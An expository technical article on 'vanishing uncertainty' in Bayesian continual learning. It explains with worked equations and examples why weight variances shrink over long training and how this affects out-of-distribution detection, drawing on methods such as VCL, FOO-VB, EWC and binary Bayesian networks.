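# Vanishing uncertainty in continual learning

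## Bayesian networks, task streams and unfamiliar inputs

Vanishing uncertainty is a fault that some neural networks develop during long training. These networks estimate how uncertain each of their predictions is. Early in training, the estimate is higher for inputs unlike anything in the training data than for familiar ones, so a user can set aside the predictions with high uncertainty. After much more training, the estimates for the two kinds of input become hard to tell apart. A classifier of handwritten digits may then label a picture of a shoe as a 7, with an uncertainty no higher than that of a real 7. In *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026) consider small devices that run all day and keep learning from what they record. Such a device has to adapt as conditions drift and flag the inputs on which its predictions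 are unreliable.

### Weights with error bars

Training an ordinary neural network gives each of its adjustable numbers, called weights, a single value. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. This distribution is called the prior before training and the posterior after it. The posterior gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights given the data. Computing it exactly is infeasible for any useful network, so most of the methods discussed here use the mean-field approximation, which gives every weight its own independent distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The inverse of the variance, 1/σ², is the weight's precision.

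To make a prediction, one draws a value for every weight, runs the input through the resulting network, repeats this with fresh draws, and averages the class probabilities. This average approximates an integral over the posterior, which Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives as the general form of a Bayesian prediction. More draws take more computation. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, use ten draws in their digit experiments and a hundred when they test a network on animal photographs.

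A toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one output, the probability of "yes", which is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose x₁ varied widely in the training data and x₂ was always zero. The data then determine w₁ closely (mean 2, σ = 0.1) but leave w₂ at its prior (mean 0, σ = 2). Two networks drawn from this distribution might have weights w₁ = 2.1, w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 1.9, w₂ = −2. On a familiar input, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they give 0.89 and 0.87. On an unfamiliar one, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, they give 0.88 and 0.12. They disagree on the unfamiliar input, without any training to recognise such inputs, because the output there depends on w₂, which the data did not constrain.

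### One network, many tasks

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning, roughly, as training one model on a stream of data whose distribution changes over time, so that new learning adds to the old without overwriting it. The old data are usually unavailable by the time the new data arrive, for reasons of privacy, security or limited computing resources. Most experiments use a sequence of separate tasks with a marked boundary after each. In a task-free version, one task gradually gives way to the next and may return later.

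When an ordinary network is trained on task A and then on task B, its accuracy on A collapses, because nothing stops the training on B from changing the weights that A depended on. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes made for B would mostly cancel out in their effect on A, but McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that they do not. According to van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on a mixture of the two, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

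Catastrophic remembering is the opposite of catastrophic forgetting. The network retains old tasks so rigidly that it can no longer learn new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, produced both failures with the same handwritten digits. With plain training, the network forgot task A as it learned task B. A penalty that held every weight equally close to its old value preserved much more of A, but kept the network from learning B properly.

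The term has a second meaning. Kaushik, Gain and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting and Remembering in Continual Learning with Optimal Relevance Mapping*, use it for a network that loses the ability to tell old data from new, an idea they trace to work by Sharkey and Sharkey in 1995. Bonnet and colleagues cite them for the term but mean the inability to learn. The meaning Kaushik and colleagues use is closer to vanishing uncertainty, and their explanation connects the two meanings. After many tasks, the evidence accumulated from past tasks far outweighs the evidence from the present one, so the new data hardly move the weights and the network responds to new inputs as if they were old ones.

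Networks without a posterior can also stop learning, so a failure to learn does not prove that weight variances have shrunk. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes this loss of plasticity as a structural change in which the network's internal representations collapse into a few dimensions.

### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

Bayes' rule offers a way to learn from a stream without storing it. Write w for all the weights together and D₁, D₂ and so on for the successive datasets. Then

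$$p(w \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) \;\propto\; p(D_t \mid w)\; p(w \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}).$$

The last factor is the posterior after the previous dataset, which serves here as the prior. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, with exact posteriors, processing the datasets one at a time gives the same answer as processing them all at once. The old data can therefore be discarded.

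The rule holds only if each dataset is new evidence. If the same dataset is entered twice, the formula counts it twice, and it never removes evidence. Bonnet and colleagues object that the rule gives every task equal weight, however outdated, and that a model that keeps returning to the same data grows increasingly overconfident. In their analysis, the variance of each weight shrinks in the long run as one over the number of updates.

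A small variance also makes a weight hard to change, because the old posterior now acts as a tight prior around the old value. *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes use of this by setting each weight's learning rate according to its uncertainty. Weights with low uncertainty after the first task then change slowly, while more uncertain weights can still adapt to later tasks. The method depends on some weights still being uncertain when those tasks arrive.

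In a real network the recursion can only be approximate. Variational continual learning (VCL), introduced by Nguyen, Li and colleagues in *Variational Continual Learning* (2017), keeps a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. After each task it multiplies this Gaussian by the likelihood of the new data, then replaces the product with the mean-field Gaussian that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate over repeated approximations. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) suggests the approximation as a possible reason why VCL did no better than plain gradient descent when all tasks shared one output layer. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) builds its method, FOO-VB, on the same recursion.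 One version, FOO-VB Diagonal, has independent Gaussian weights and no forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, keeps a single value for each weight. During training on task B it adds to the loss a penalty

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (w_i - w^{*}_{A,i})^2,$$

a spring that pulls each weight back toward its value after task A. The stiffness Fᵢ estimates the curvature of task A's loss, that is, how strongly A's data pin the weight down, and λ sets the importance of the old task against the new. The spring is the recursive rule in disguise: it is what remains when one approximates the posterior of task A by a Gaussian with precision Fᵢ. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit test and again found much less forgetting, at a slight cost to the learning of new tasks.

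Synaptic intelligence (SI), introduced by Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, uses the same kind of spring but calculates the stiffness differently. Throughout training, it adds up how much each weight's movements have lowered the loss, and at the end of the task it divides that total by the squared distance the weight has travelled. EWC takes its measurement only once, at the final values of the weights.

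EWC and SI both store something like a precision for every weight, but at prediction time they use a single network, with no distribution over weights to sample from.

### Noise and ignorance in a prediction

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is the entropy of its class probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits.

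A high value can have two quite different sources. The outcome may be noisy, and Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a coin flip: however many flips the model has trained on, its best prediction is one half for each side. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the data may have left the weights poorly determined, in which case more data would help, and this is epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal separate the two with an identity, here written for an input x, a label y and training data D:

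$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H[p(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(w,y\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the sampled networks' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between prediction and weights, which is how much one could expect to learn about the weights from being told the true label of x. It is zero when all the sampled networks give the same probabilities. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with this measure and the split.

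The two toy networks above give these values, in bits. In the last row, the spread of w₂ is 0.02 instead of 2, so the draws for that weight are 0.02 and −0.02.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Unfamiliar, small spread | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |

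The first two inputs have the same aleatoric part and differ only in the epistemic part. In the last row the epistemic part has disappeared, although the training data contain no more information about w₂ than before. The total is still high, but the values are now those of a coin flip, so ignorance is counted as noise. In a larger network, the sampled networks may agree on a confident wrong class instead of a probability of one half, and then the total is low as well. The mutual information can never exceed the total, as Smith and Gal note, so a confident average prediction always has a low epistemic score.

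*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) finds incoherencies in both the aleatoric and epistemic measures and questions whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum of the two. The aleatoric part also depends on the model being right about the noise, and the last row of the table shows that the model can be wrong. Bonnet and colleagues and Cottart and colleagues nonetheless use this decomposition.

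### Scoring detection, and a stream of shuffled digits

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags every input whose uncertainty score passes some threshold. To compare models without picking a threshold, researchers report the ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For example, if three familiar images score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and three OOD images score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, the OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the ROC AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Dividing all six scores by a thousand would not change this result, because only their order matters. A model's uncertainty can therefore shrink a great deal without lowering the ROC AUC, provided that it shrinks evenly across inputs.

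The standard test stream is Permuted MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. For each task, the experimenter picks a new random shuffle of the 784 pixels and applies it to every image, keeping the labels the same. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that each task is as hard as the original and needs a different solution. The supply of new tasks is practically endless, which suits the study of long streams, though few streams outside the laboratory change so abruptly and completely. Bonnet and colleagues train a small network on 200 such tasks in sequence, then use the most recent permutation as the familiar data and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, as the OOD data.

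### One name for two situations

The name "vanishing uncertainty" comes from Bonnet and colleagues, who used it in a heading of their April 2025 preprint and again in their October 2025 paper. In both, it appears with an experiment in which the task never changes. A network trains on ordinary MNIST for 1,000 passes, and the experiment tests whether its uncertainty still distinguishes MNIST from other images. They report that in FOO-VB Diagonal the weight variances collapse and the epistemic uncertainty falls with them. They also use the name for ordinary networks, which have no weight variances, but attribute the problem there to a different cause, overconfident output neurons.

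The paper's closing discussion uses the term more broadly, listing vanishing uncertainty with catastrophic forgetting and catastrophic remembering as one of three problems of continual learning. The paper's own update, MESU (Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty), is meant to address all three by letting the influence of old evidence fade. The support for this broader use comes mainly from the stream of 200 permuted tasks. Other researchers had seen variances fall on such streams before the problem had a name. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) reports that the average uncertainty of the weights fell over five permuted tasks, and treats this as the expected course of learning. Cottart and colleagues describe a more severe version in networks whose weights are either −1 or +1. On a long stream, the probability of each value drifts to 0 or 1, the sampled networks become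 nearly identical, and a weight hardly ever changes sign again.

Repeated data and new tasks cause different problems for a posterior. When a network is trained on the same images a thousand times, each update treats them as new evidence, and the variances shrink more than the information in the images justifies. In a stream of new tasks the evidence is new, so some narrowing is correct under Bayes' rule. The difficulty there is more that one small network, with an independent distribution for every weight, has to handle all the tasks at once.

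The evidence also differs. For the repeated images, Bonnet and colleagues plot the average spread of the weights alongside the detection score throughout training, so a reader can compare them. On the task stream, the network that never forgets also stops learning new tasks well. Its poor detection there could therefore come from collapsed variances or from a bad fit to the most recent permutation, whose images count as familiar in the test.

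## Why weight variances shrink as data accumulate

In a Bayesian update without forgetting, each batch of data adds to a weight's precision, and the variance is one over the total precision. A single Gaussian weight is enough to show how quickly the variance falls. The variance is harder to predict in whole networks, where some of the shrinkage has no basis in the data.

### One weight, many updates

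Suppose a weight w currently has mean μ and variance σ². Up to a constant, its log density is −(w − μ)²/2σ². Suppose too that the loss on the next batch, which is minus the log of the likelihood, is a parabola ½H(w − a)², with curvature H and its lowest point at a. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood, so their logarithms add. The sum is another parabola, and comparing the coefficients of w² gives

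$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + H.$$

After t batches of equal curvature the variance is

$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2+Ht}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{Ht}\quad\text{for large } t.$$

With a prior variance of 1 and H = 0.01, the variance is 0.5 after 100 updates, about 0.0099 after 10,000 and about 0.0001 after a million. The prior matters for the first few hundred updates, after which the variance falls to a tenth each time the amount of data grows tenfold.

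The formula includes the curvature but not the lowest point a, so a batch that contradicts all the earlier ones shrinks the variance exactly as much as a batch that agrees with them. A weight with zero curvature keeps its prior variance forever, as w₂ did in the two-input toy network because its input was always zero. In ordinary MNIST, the border pixels are blank in nearly every image, so the data barely constrain the weights that lead from them. Each task of Permuted MNIST moves the blank pixels, so a long enough stream of tasks constrains every input weight.

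The loss of a real network is not a parabola, but Bonnet and colleagues arrive at the same law for one in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*. They measure a weight's curvature by how fast the loss, averaged over draws of the weights, rises as that weight's spread widens. Without forgetting, their update for small steps is

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}H\sigma_t^2\right).$$

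Squaring and inverting this shows that each step adds about H to 1/σ², as before. The derivation assumes that all the data come from one distribution and the curvature stays constant.

Curvature can also fall during training, and then the variances shrink less than the law predicts. If a two-class classifier assigns probability p to the right answer, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output z is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so a network that already fits its training images very well gains little precision from more of them.

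### The FOO-VB update and its theorem

Zeno, Golan and colleagues, who introduced FOO-VB in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, do not assume a parabola. For each mini-batch they look for the Gaussian that minimises the sum of two terms: its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous Gaussian, and the expected loss on the batch. Write a draw of the weight as μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal number, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight at the draw. Setting the derivatives of the sum to zero gives two conditions:

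$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g], \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g\varepsilon] - \sigma^2 = 0.$$

The second condition is a quadratic equation in the new spread. Its positive root is the variance update of FOO-VB Diagonal:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[g\varepsilon]\right)^2}\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g\varepsilon].$$

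For each update, the algorithm averages over ten draws from the old distribution. Strictly, it should use draws from the new distribution, but it does not have those yet. It takes a single step for each mini-batch.

Whether the spread σ grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of E[gε]. A draw with positive ε lies above the mean. If the loss curves upward, the gradient there is larger than at the mirror-image draw below the mean, so gε is positive on average and σ falls. If the loss curves downward, σ rises. For the parabola, E[gε] is H times the spread, and substituting Hσ_new into the quadratic gives exactly the earlier sum, 1/σ²_new = 1/σ² + H.

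Zeno and colleagues prove that E[gε] is at least κσ for any strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature is at least some positive number κ at every point and in every direction. The proof pairs each positive draw ε with −ε. The two gradients differ by at least 2κσε, and multiplying by ε and averaging over the positive half of the bell curve gives κσ. So if every loss in the stream is strongly convex, every σ falls at every step. σ can stop falling only at zero, where the posterior has collapsed to a single network. Strong convexity along one weight's axis is enough to make that weight's σ fall.

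### Why networks need not follow the theorem

The loss of a neural network is not convex. At ridges and saddle points, the curvature along some weights is negative, and the FOO-VB update increases the variance of those weights. Zeno and colleagues consider this sensible, since a learner should settle into minima and move away from saddles.

The variance can even settle at a positive value. Take the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1. When the weight has mean 0 and variance σ², the average curvature over the draws is 3σ² − 1. The variance therefore grows when it is below 1/3 and shrinks when it is above, so it settles at 1/3. This balance is easily upset, because once the mean moves close to either minimum, the average curvature is positive and the variance shrinks as before.

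Negative curvature probably protects variance only temporarily, because the curvature along any weight is zero or positive at a minimum of the loss. Lasting variance has to come mainly from flat directions, along which the loss barely changes. Large networks have many of these, and Zeno and colleagues suppose that any one task needs only a fraction of the weights. They conclude that σ does not generally go to zero in networks, and cite a histogram of its values after 5,000 passes over MNIST. Bonnet and colleagues, however, report that the same algorithm collapses within 1,000 passes, and the theorem is compatible with either outcome.

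Some methods lack even this protection. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* derives an update for a network whose output it treats as linear in each weight. Apart from a term for weight drift, each observation adds to a weight's precision the squared derivative of the output with respect to that weight, divided by the noise variance. Because squares are never negative, these additions never lower the precision. EWC's importance scores have the same property because they are averages of squared gradients.

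### Small variances, small steps

The parabola also shows how the mean moves. Comparing the terms in w instead of w² gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - \sigma_{\text{new}}^2\,H(\mu-a),$$

and H(μ − a) is the gradient of the loss at the old mean. The variance is therefore the step size, both here and in FOO-VB. In the worked example, a gradient of a given size moves the weight 5,000 times less after a million updates than after 100.

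This schedule is ideal as long as the target stays fixed. With a weak prior, the weight's mean is the average of the lowest points of all t batches so far, so the latest one counts for 1/t. If the target moves, the mean adapts slowly. Suppose the first 10,000 batches have their lowest point at −1 and all later ones have it at +1. After the change, the mean needs 10,000 batches to reach 0 and 90,000 to reach 0.8. An ordinary network with a constant learning rate would take the same time to cover this distance regardless of how long it had trained before.

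Zeno and colleagues rely on this slowing to prevent forgetting, which works only while enough uncertain weights remain. Methods that don't use σ² as their step size can also become rigid. In VCL, the divergence from the old posterior includes the term (μ_new − μ)²/2σ², where μ and σ² are the old mean and variance. This term is a quadratic penalty like the one in EWC, with a strength proportional to the precision, 1/σ². If the penalty is strong enough, even an optimiser that takes large steps ends up near the old mean.

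UCB, the method of *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, ties step size to variance more loosely than FOO-VB does, making the learning rate of each mean proportional to σ instead of σ². If a variance falls by a factor of 10,000, the FOO-VB step falls by the same factor and the UCB step by a factor of 100. UCB also holds the rates constant during a task and rescales them only when the task ends, and it worked best when the learning rate of the spread was not rescaled. UCB's loss keeps the original prior instead of replacing it with the last posterior, so precisions do not add up across tasks as they do in the derivation above. A weight can still become slow to change if each new task leaves it with a small σ, and Bonnet and colleagues list UCB among the methods that suffer from catastrophic remembering.

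### Weights with only two values

In the binary networks of Cottart and colleagues, a weight is either −1 or +1, and a single number λ sets the odds. The chance of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2λ)), the mean is tanh(λ), and the variance is

$$1-\tanh^2(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\cosh^2(\lambda)}.$$

| λ | Chance of +1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
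| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 |

At λ = 3, only about one draw in 400 gives −1.

Bayes' rule updates a quantity with two possible values by adding to its log odds, which here are 2λ. Suppose each batch slightly favours +1 and raises λ by 0.01. After 300 updates, λ is 3 and the variance is about 0.01. The Gaussian weight in the worked example needed roughly 10,000 updates to reach that variance. From then on, the binary variance falls almost exponentially, as about 4e^(−2λ), whereas the Gaussian variance falls as 1/t.

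Contrary evidence lowers λ and so raises the variance again, whereas the variance of the Gaussian weight cannot rise under a parabolic loss. If the batches conflict, λ fluctuates instead of growing steadily. Once λ is large, a little contrary evidence has almost no visible effect. After 1,000 batches in favour of +1, λ is 10. A hundred batches in favour of −1 lower it to 9, where the chance of drawing −1 is still only about one in 66 million.

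Binary weights also follow the same step-size rule as Gaussian weights. Cottart and colleagues' derivation shows that, without the forgetting term, λ changes by minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight's mean. The slope of tanh(λ) is 1/cosh²(λ), which is also the weight's variance, so the mean moves by roughly the variance times that gradient. The "frozen synapses" they describe are therefore the binary equivalent of slow-moving Gaussian weights, but binary weights can freeze much sooner.

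### Narrowing that the data justify

The variance should shrink as 1/(Ht) if every batch is new, bears on the weight, and comes from a source that one setting of the weights can describe. A network trained on a million different images of digits, for example, should have very small variances for the weights that matter for digits, because keeping them large would throw away information.

The same calculation gives a wrong answer when one of those conditions fails, and the error can't be detected from the small variance. Even when they all hold, a poor approximation of the posterior can produce variances smaller than the data justify.

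### Repeated passes over the same data

Making k passes over a dataset D with an online update gives a posterior proportional to p(D | w)ᵏ p(w), which is the correct posterior for k independent datasets that happen to be identical. If each update in the worked example uses one image and the dataset has 60,000 images, one pass leaves a variance of about 0.0017, which is correct. A thousand passes leave about 0.0000017. The mean barely changes after the first pass, so checking accuracy would not reveal that the variance is too small.

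FOO-VB makes the posterior after each mini-batch the prior for the next one. Zeno and colleagues make 20 passes over each task in their abrupt version of Permuted MNIST, so every image counts 20 times. By the formula for a parabola, this makes the spread of a well-determined weight too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A single pass would avoid the double counting, but each update is only one approximate step, and the early ones start from an untrained network, so several passes may be necessary to get the means right.

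VCL can make many passes over a task's data without counting them more than once, because it replaces the prior only at the end of the task. Until then, each pass works to minimise the same objective, in which the data appear once. VCL therefore has to know where each task ends. If an old task returns and is presented as a new one, VCL too counts its data again.

Recursive Bayesian updating assumes that batches are independent given the weights. Exact repetition is the extreme violation of this assumption, but near-duplicates also violate it. A camera that films an empty room for a minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 images with hardly more information than one. An update that treats them as 1,800 independent observations will be overconfident after a single pass.

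### Tasks that no single setting fits

New data can also mislead a model when every calculation is exact, as Kessler, Cobb and colleagues show with a simple example. Their model has one parameter, the mean of a stream of noisy numbers, and updates a Gaussian posterior over it after each number. The first task has 110 numbers scattered around −1, and the second has 110 scattered around +1. The model learns the first task well, but its estimate then drifts to near 0, which is the average of the two tasks and a poor answer to either. When the first task has 20 numbers and the second has 200, the final estimate is much closer to the second task's mean.

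They use the example to explain forgetting, but it also shows why the variance shrinks. Each number raises the precision, the inverse of the variance, by one over the noise variance, whatever the number's value. If the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, the variance after all 220 numbers is 1/221, a standard deviation of about 0.07. The model then puts almost all its probability near 0, although the data cluster around two values that are each about 15 standard deviations away. In the uneven version, the mean ends near 0.81 with the same variance.

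The model wrongly assumes that a single value underlies the whole stream, so statisticians would call it misspecified. A mixture of two means would fit. Bayes' rule compares parameter values within a model but cannot reject the model itself. Kessler and colleagues point out that being sure a model suits all the tasks requires having data from all of them in advance, which continual learning rules out.

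A small network trained on a long stream of permuted digits may well be in this position. Bonnet and colleagues train a network with 50 hidden units on 200 such tasks, which gives it about 40,000 weights, or 200 per task. If no setting of those weights handles all 200 permutations, the precisions will keep rising around a compromise between them.

### Correlations that the approximation leaves out

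The mean-field approximation introduces an error of its own. Suppose the true posterior over several weights is a Gaussian with precision matrix Λ. For independent Gaussians with variances σᵢ², the part of the divergence that depends on those variances is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\Lambda_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2\right),$$

which is smallest at σᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ. This is the variance that weight i would have if all the other weights were known. Its actual variance, with the others uncertain, is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of Λ, which is never smaller and can be far larger.

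Consider two weights with inputs x₁ and x₂ that were always equal in training. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ and contain nothing about the difference. Each batch adds H to all four entries of the precision matrix. With prior variances of 1 and H = 0.01, 10,000 updates turn the matrix into

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true variance of each weight is 101/201, just above 0.5, and more data of this kind will never reduce it below 0.5. The mean-field variance is 1/101, about 0.0099, and keeps falling towards zero as data accumulate.

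The consequences are worst for unfamiliar inputs. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output depends on w₁ − w₂, whose true variance is 2, the same as before training. The mean-field posterior gives a variance of 0.02, a hundred times too low. For the familiar input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the mean-field variance is also 0.02, but the true value is 0.01. The approximation therefore gives both inputs the same uncertainty, although their true variances differ by a factor of 200.

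Storing all the correlations is impractical. Zeno and colleagues calculate that the full matrix for one layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs would take about 95 gigabytes. Their compressed version uses two small matrices per layer and takes 1.2 megabytes. Over ten permuted tasks, it retained more of the first task than the diagonal version did. But according to Bonnet and colleagues, it is also more prone to catastrophic remembering, so representing the correlations better is not enough to keep a network able to learn.

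### Errors passed from one posterior to the next

In the equal-inputs example, a single mean-field update understates each weight's variance by only about one part in 10,000. But each update starts from the result of the previous one, and after 10,000 updates the variance is about 50 times too small.

Kessler and colleagues tested whether a much better posterior would solve the problem. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. Given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior, with all its correlations and separate peaks. The network had only ten hidden units and learned five tasks that involved separating circles from squares in a plane. The method needs a formula for the prior's density, which samples alone don't provide, so after each task the researchers fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples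 and used it as the next prior.

The network still forgot the earlier tasks. It did little better than VCL with a single output layer and clearly worse than VCL with a separate output layer for each task. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results. Misspecification cannot explain the forgetting, since the same network reached an accuracy of 1.0 when it trained on all five tasks together. The sampling also appeared sound, because the chains passed the usual convergence checks and networks drawn from the mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples.

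Kessler and colleagues blame the mixture, which fitted the bulk of the samples but removed probability from regions of weight space that the next task needed. This is another form of unjustified certainty. Where a prior has almost no probability, only overwhelming evidence from the next dataset can restore it. The experiment measured accuracy rather than the width of the posteriors, and its five small tasks provide little evidence about long streams. But it does show that accurate sampling within each task is not enough if the summary passed to the next task is poor.

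Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, try to limit the damage that any one bad summary can do. Ordinary VCL builds each posterior on the previous one alone and inherits its whole error. But the same target has other descriptions. The posterior after task 10 is the posterior after task 9 updated with the data of task 10, and equally the posterior after task 8 updated with the data of tasks 9 and 10. If every stored posterior were exact, all these descriptions would agree. Since they are approximate, Melo and colleagues average n of them:

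$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-i}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D_{t-i}\mid w)\right]\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,q_{t-i-1}\right).$$

Each of the n stored posteriors contributes only 1/n of the regularization. The method also replays data from recent tasks, weighted so that they are not counted twice. With n = 3, for example, the previous task's data enter directly with weight 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 comes through the only one of the three stored posteriors that already includes them. A second version gives recent posteriors more weight than older ones.

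Melo and colleagues tested both versions on ten permuted tasks with a single output layer and a tight limit on replay. After the last task, average accuracy across all ten was 0.78 for VCL, 0.88 for the equal average and 0.89 for the version that favours recent posteriors. Plain VCL does not replay old data, and giving it a small store of old examples raised its accuracy to 0.81, so replay of that kind accounts for only some of the gain. Adding the new objective to UCB raised its accuracy from 0.83 to 0.88.

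These results support the claim that errors accumulate from one posterior to the next, but they measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the errors shrink the posterior's variances, displace its means, or both. The remedy also requires keeping several old posteriors and some old data, and increasing n helped up to a point and then hurt.

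## How shrinking variances affect detection, and how this is measured

Small weight variances alone do not stop a network from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detection works as long as the sampled networks' predictions differ more from one another on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which can remain true even as the differences shrink on both.

### From weight variance to disagreement

For an output z = Σ wᵢxᵢ with independent weights, the variance of the output is

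$$v=\mathrm{Var}(z)=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,x_i^2.$$

A weight contributes to this sum only if its variance and its input are both nonzero. In the two-input toy network, the output variance is 0.01 for the familiar input (1, 0) and 4 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1). With hidden layers, the formula still holds approximately for small variances if we replace xᵢ with the derivative of the output with respect to weight i. For a first-layer weight, this derivative is the pixel value times a factor from the later layers.

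The next step is from the output to the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope is p(1 − p), so the variance of the probability is about p²(1 − p)²v. The entropy of a two-class prediction has second derivative −1/(p(1 − p)). Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy, and for small v this difference is half the variance of the probability times the size of that second derivative:

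$$I\;\approx\;\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\cdot p^2(1-p)^2\,v\;=\;\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v.$$

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. With v = 0.1, the mutual information is 0.0125 nats at p = 0.5 and about 0.0005 nats at p = 0.99. The approximation is inaccurate when v is large. For example, if two sampled networks give z = −2 and z = 2, then v = 4 and the formula gives 0.5 nats, while the exact value is 0.33 nats.

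A low score can therefore mean that the sampled networks give similar values of z, or that z is so far from zero that the differences between them hardly change the probability. For example, an unfamiliar input with v = 0.1 and p = 0.999 has a score of 0.00005 nats, while a familiar one with v = 0.01 and p = 0.95 has a score of 0.00024 nats, even though the unfamiliar input has ten times the output variance.

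### Ranking and level

If every weight variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and the means don't change, the output variance falls by the same factor for every input. So does the mutual information, provided v was already small. Scaling every input's score by the same factor doesn't change the ROC AUC.

The 1/(Ht) law nearly produces this situation. The table below compares a weight that familiar inputs use often (H = 0.01) with one they rarely use (H = 0.0001), both with a prior variance of 1.

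| Updates | Variance, often used | Variance, rarely used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

The ratio approaches 100, the ratio of the two curvatures. An unfamiliar input that relies on the rarely used weight becomes easier to detect at first and then stays equally easy, however small both variances get. If the ROC AUC falls during long training, something other than the 1/(Ht) law must be contributing.

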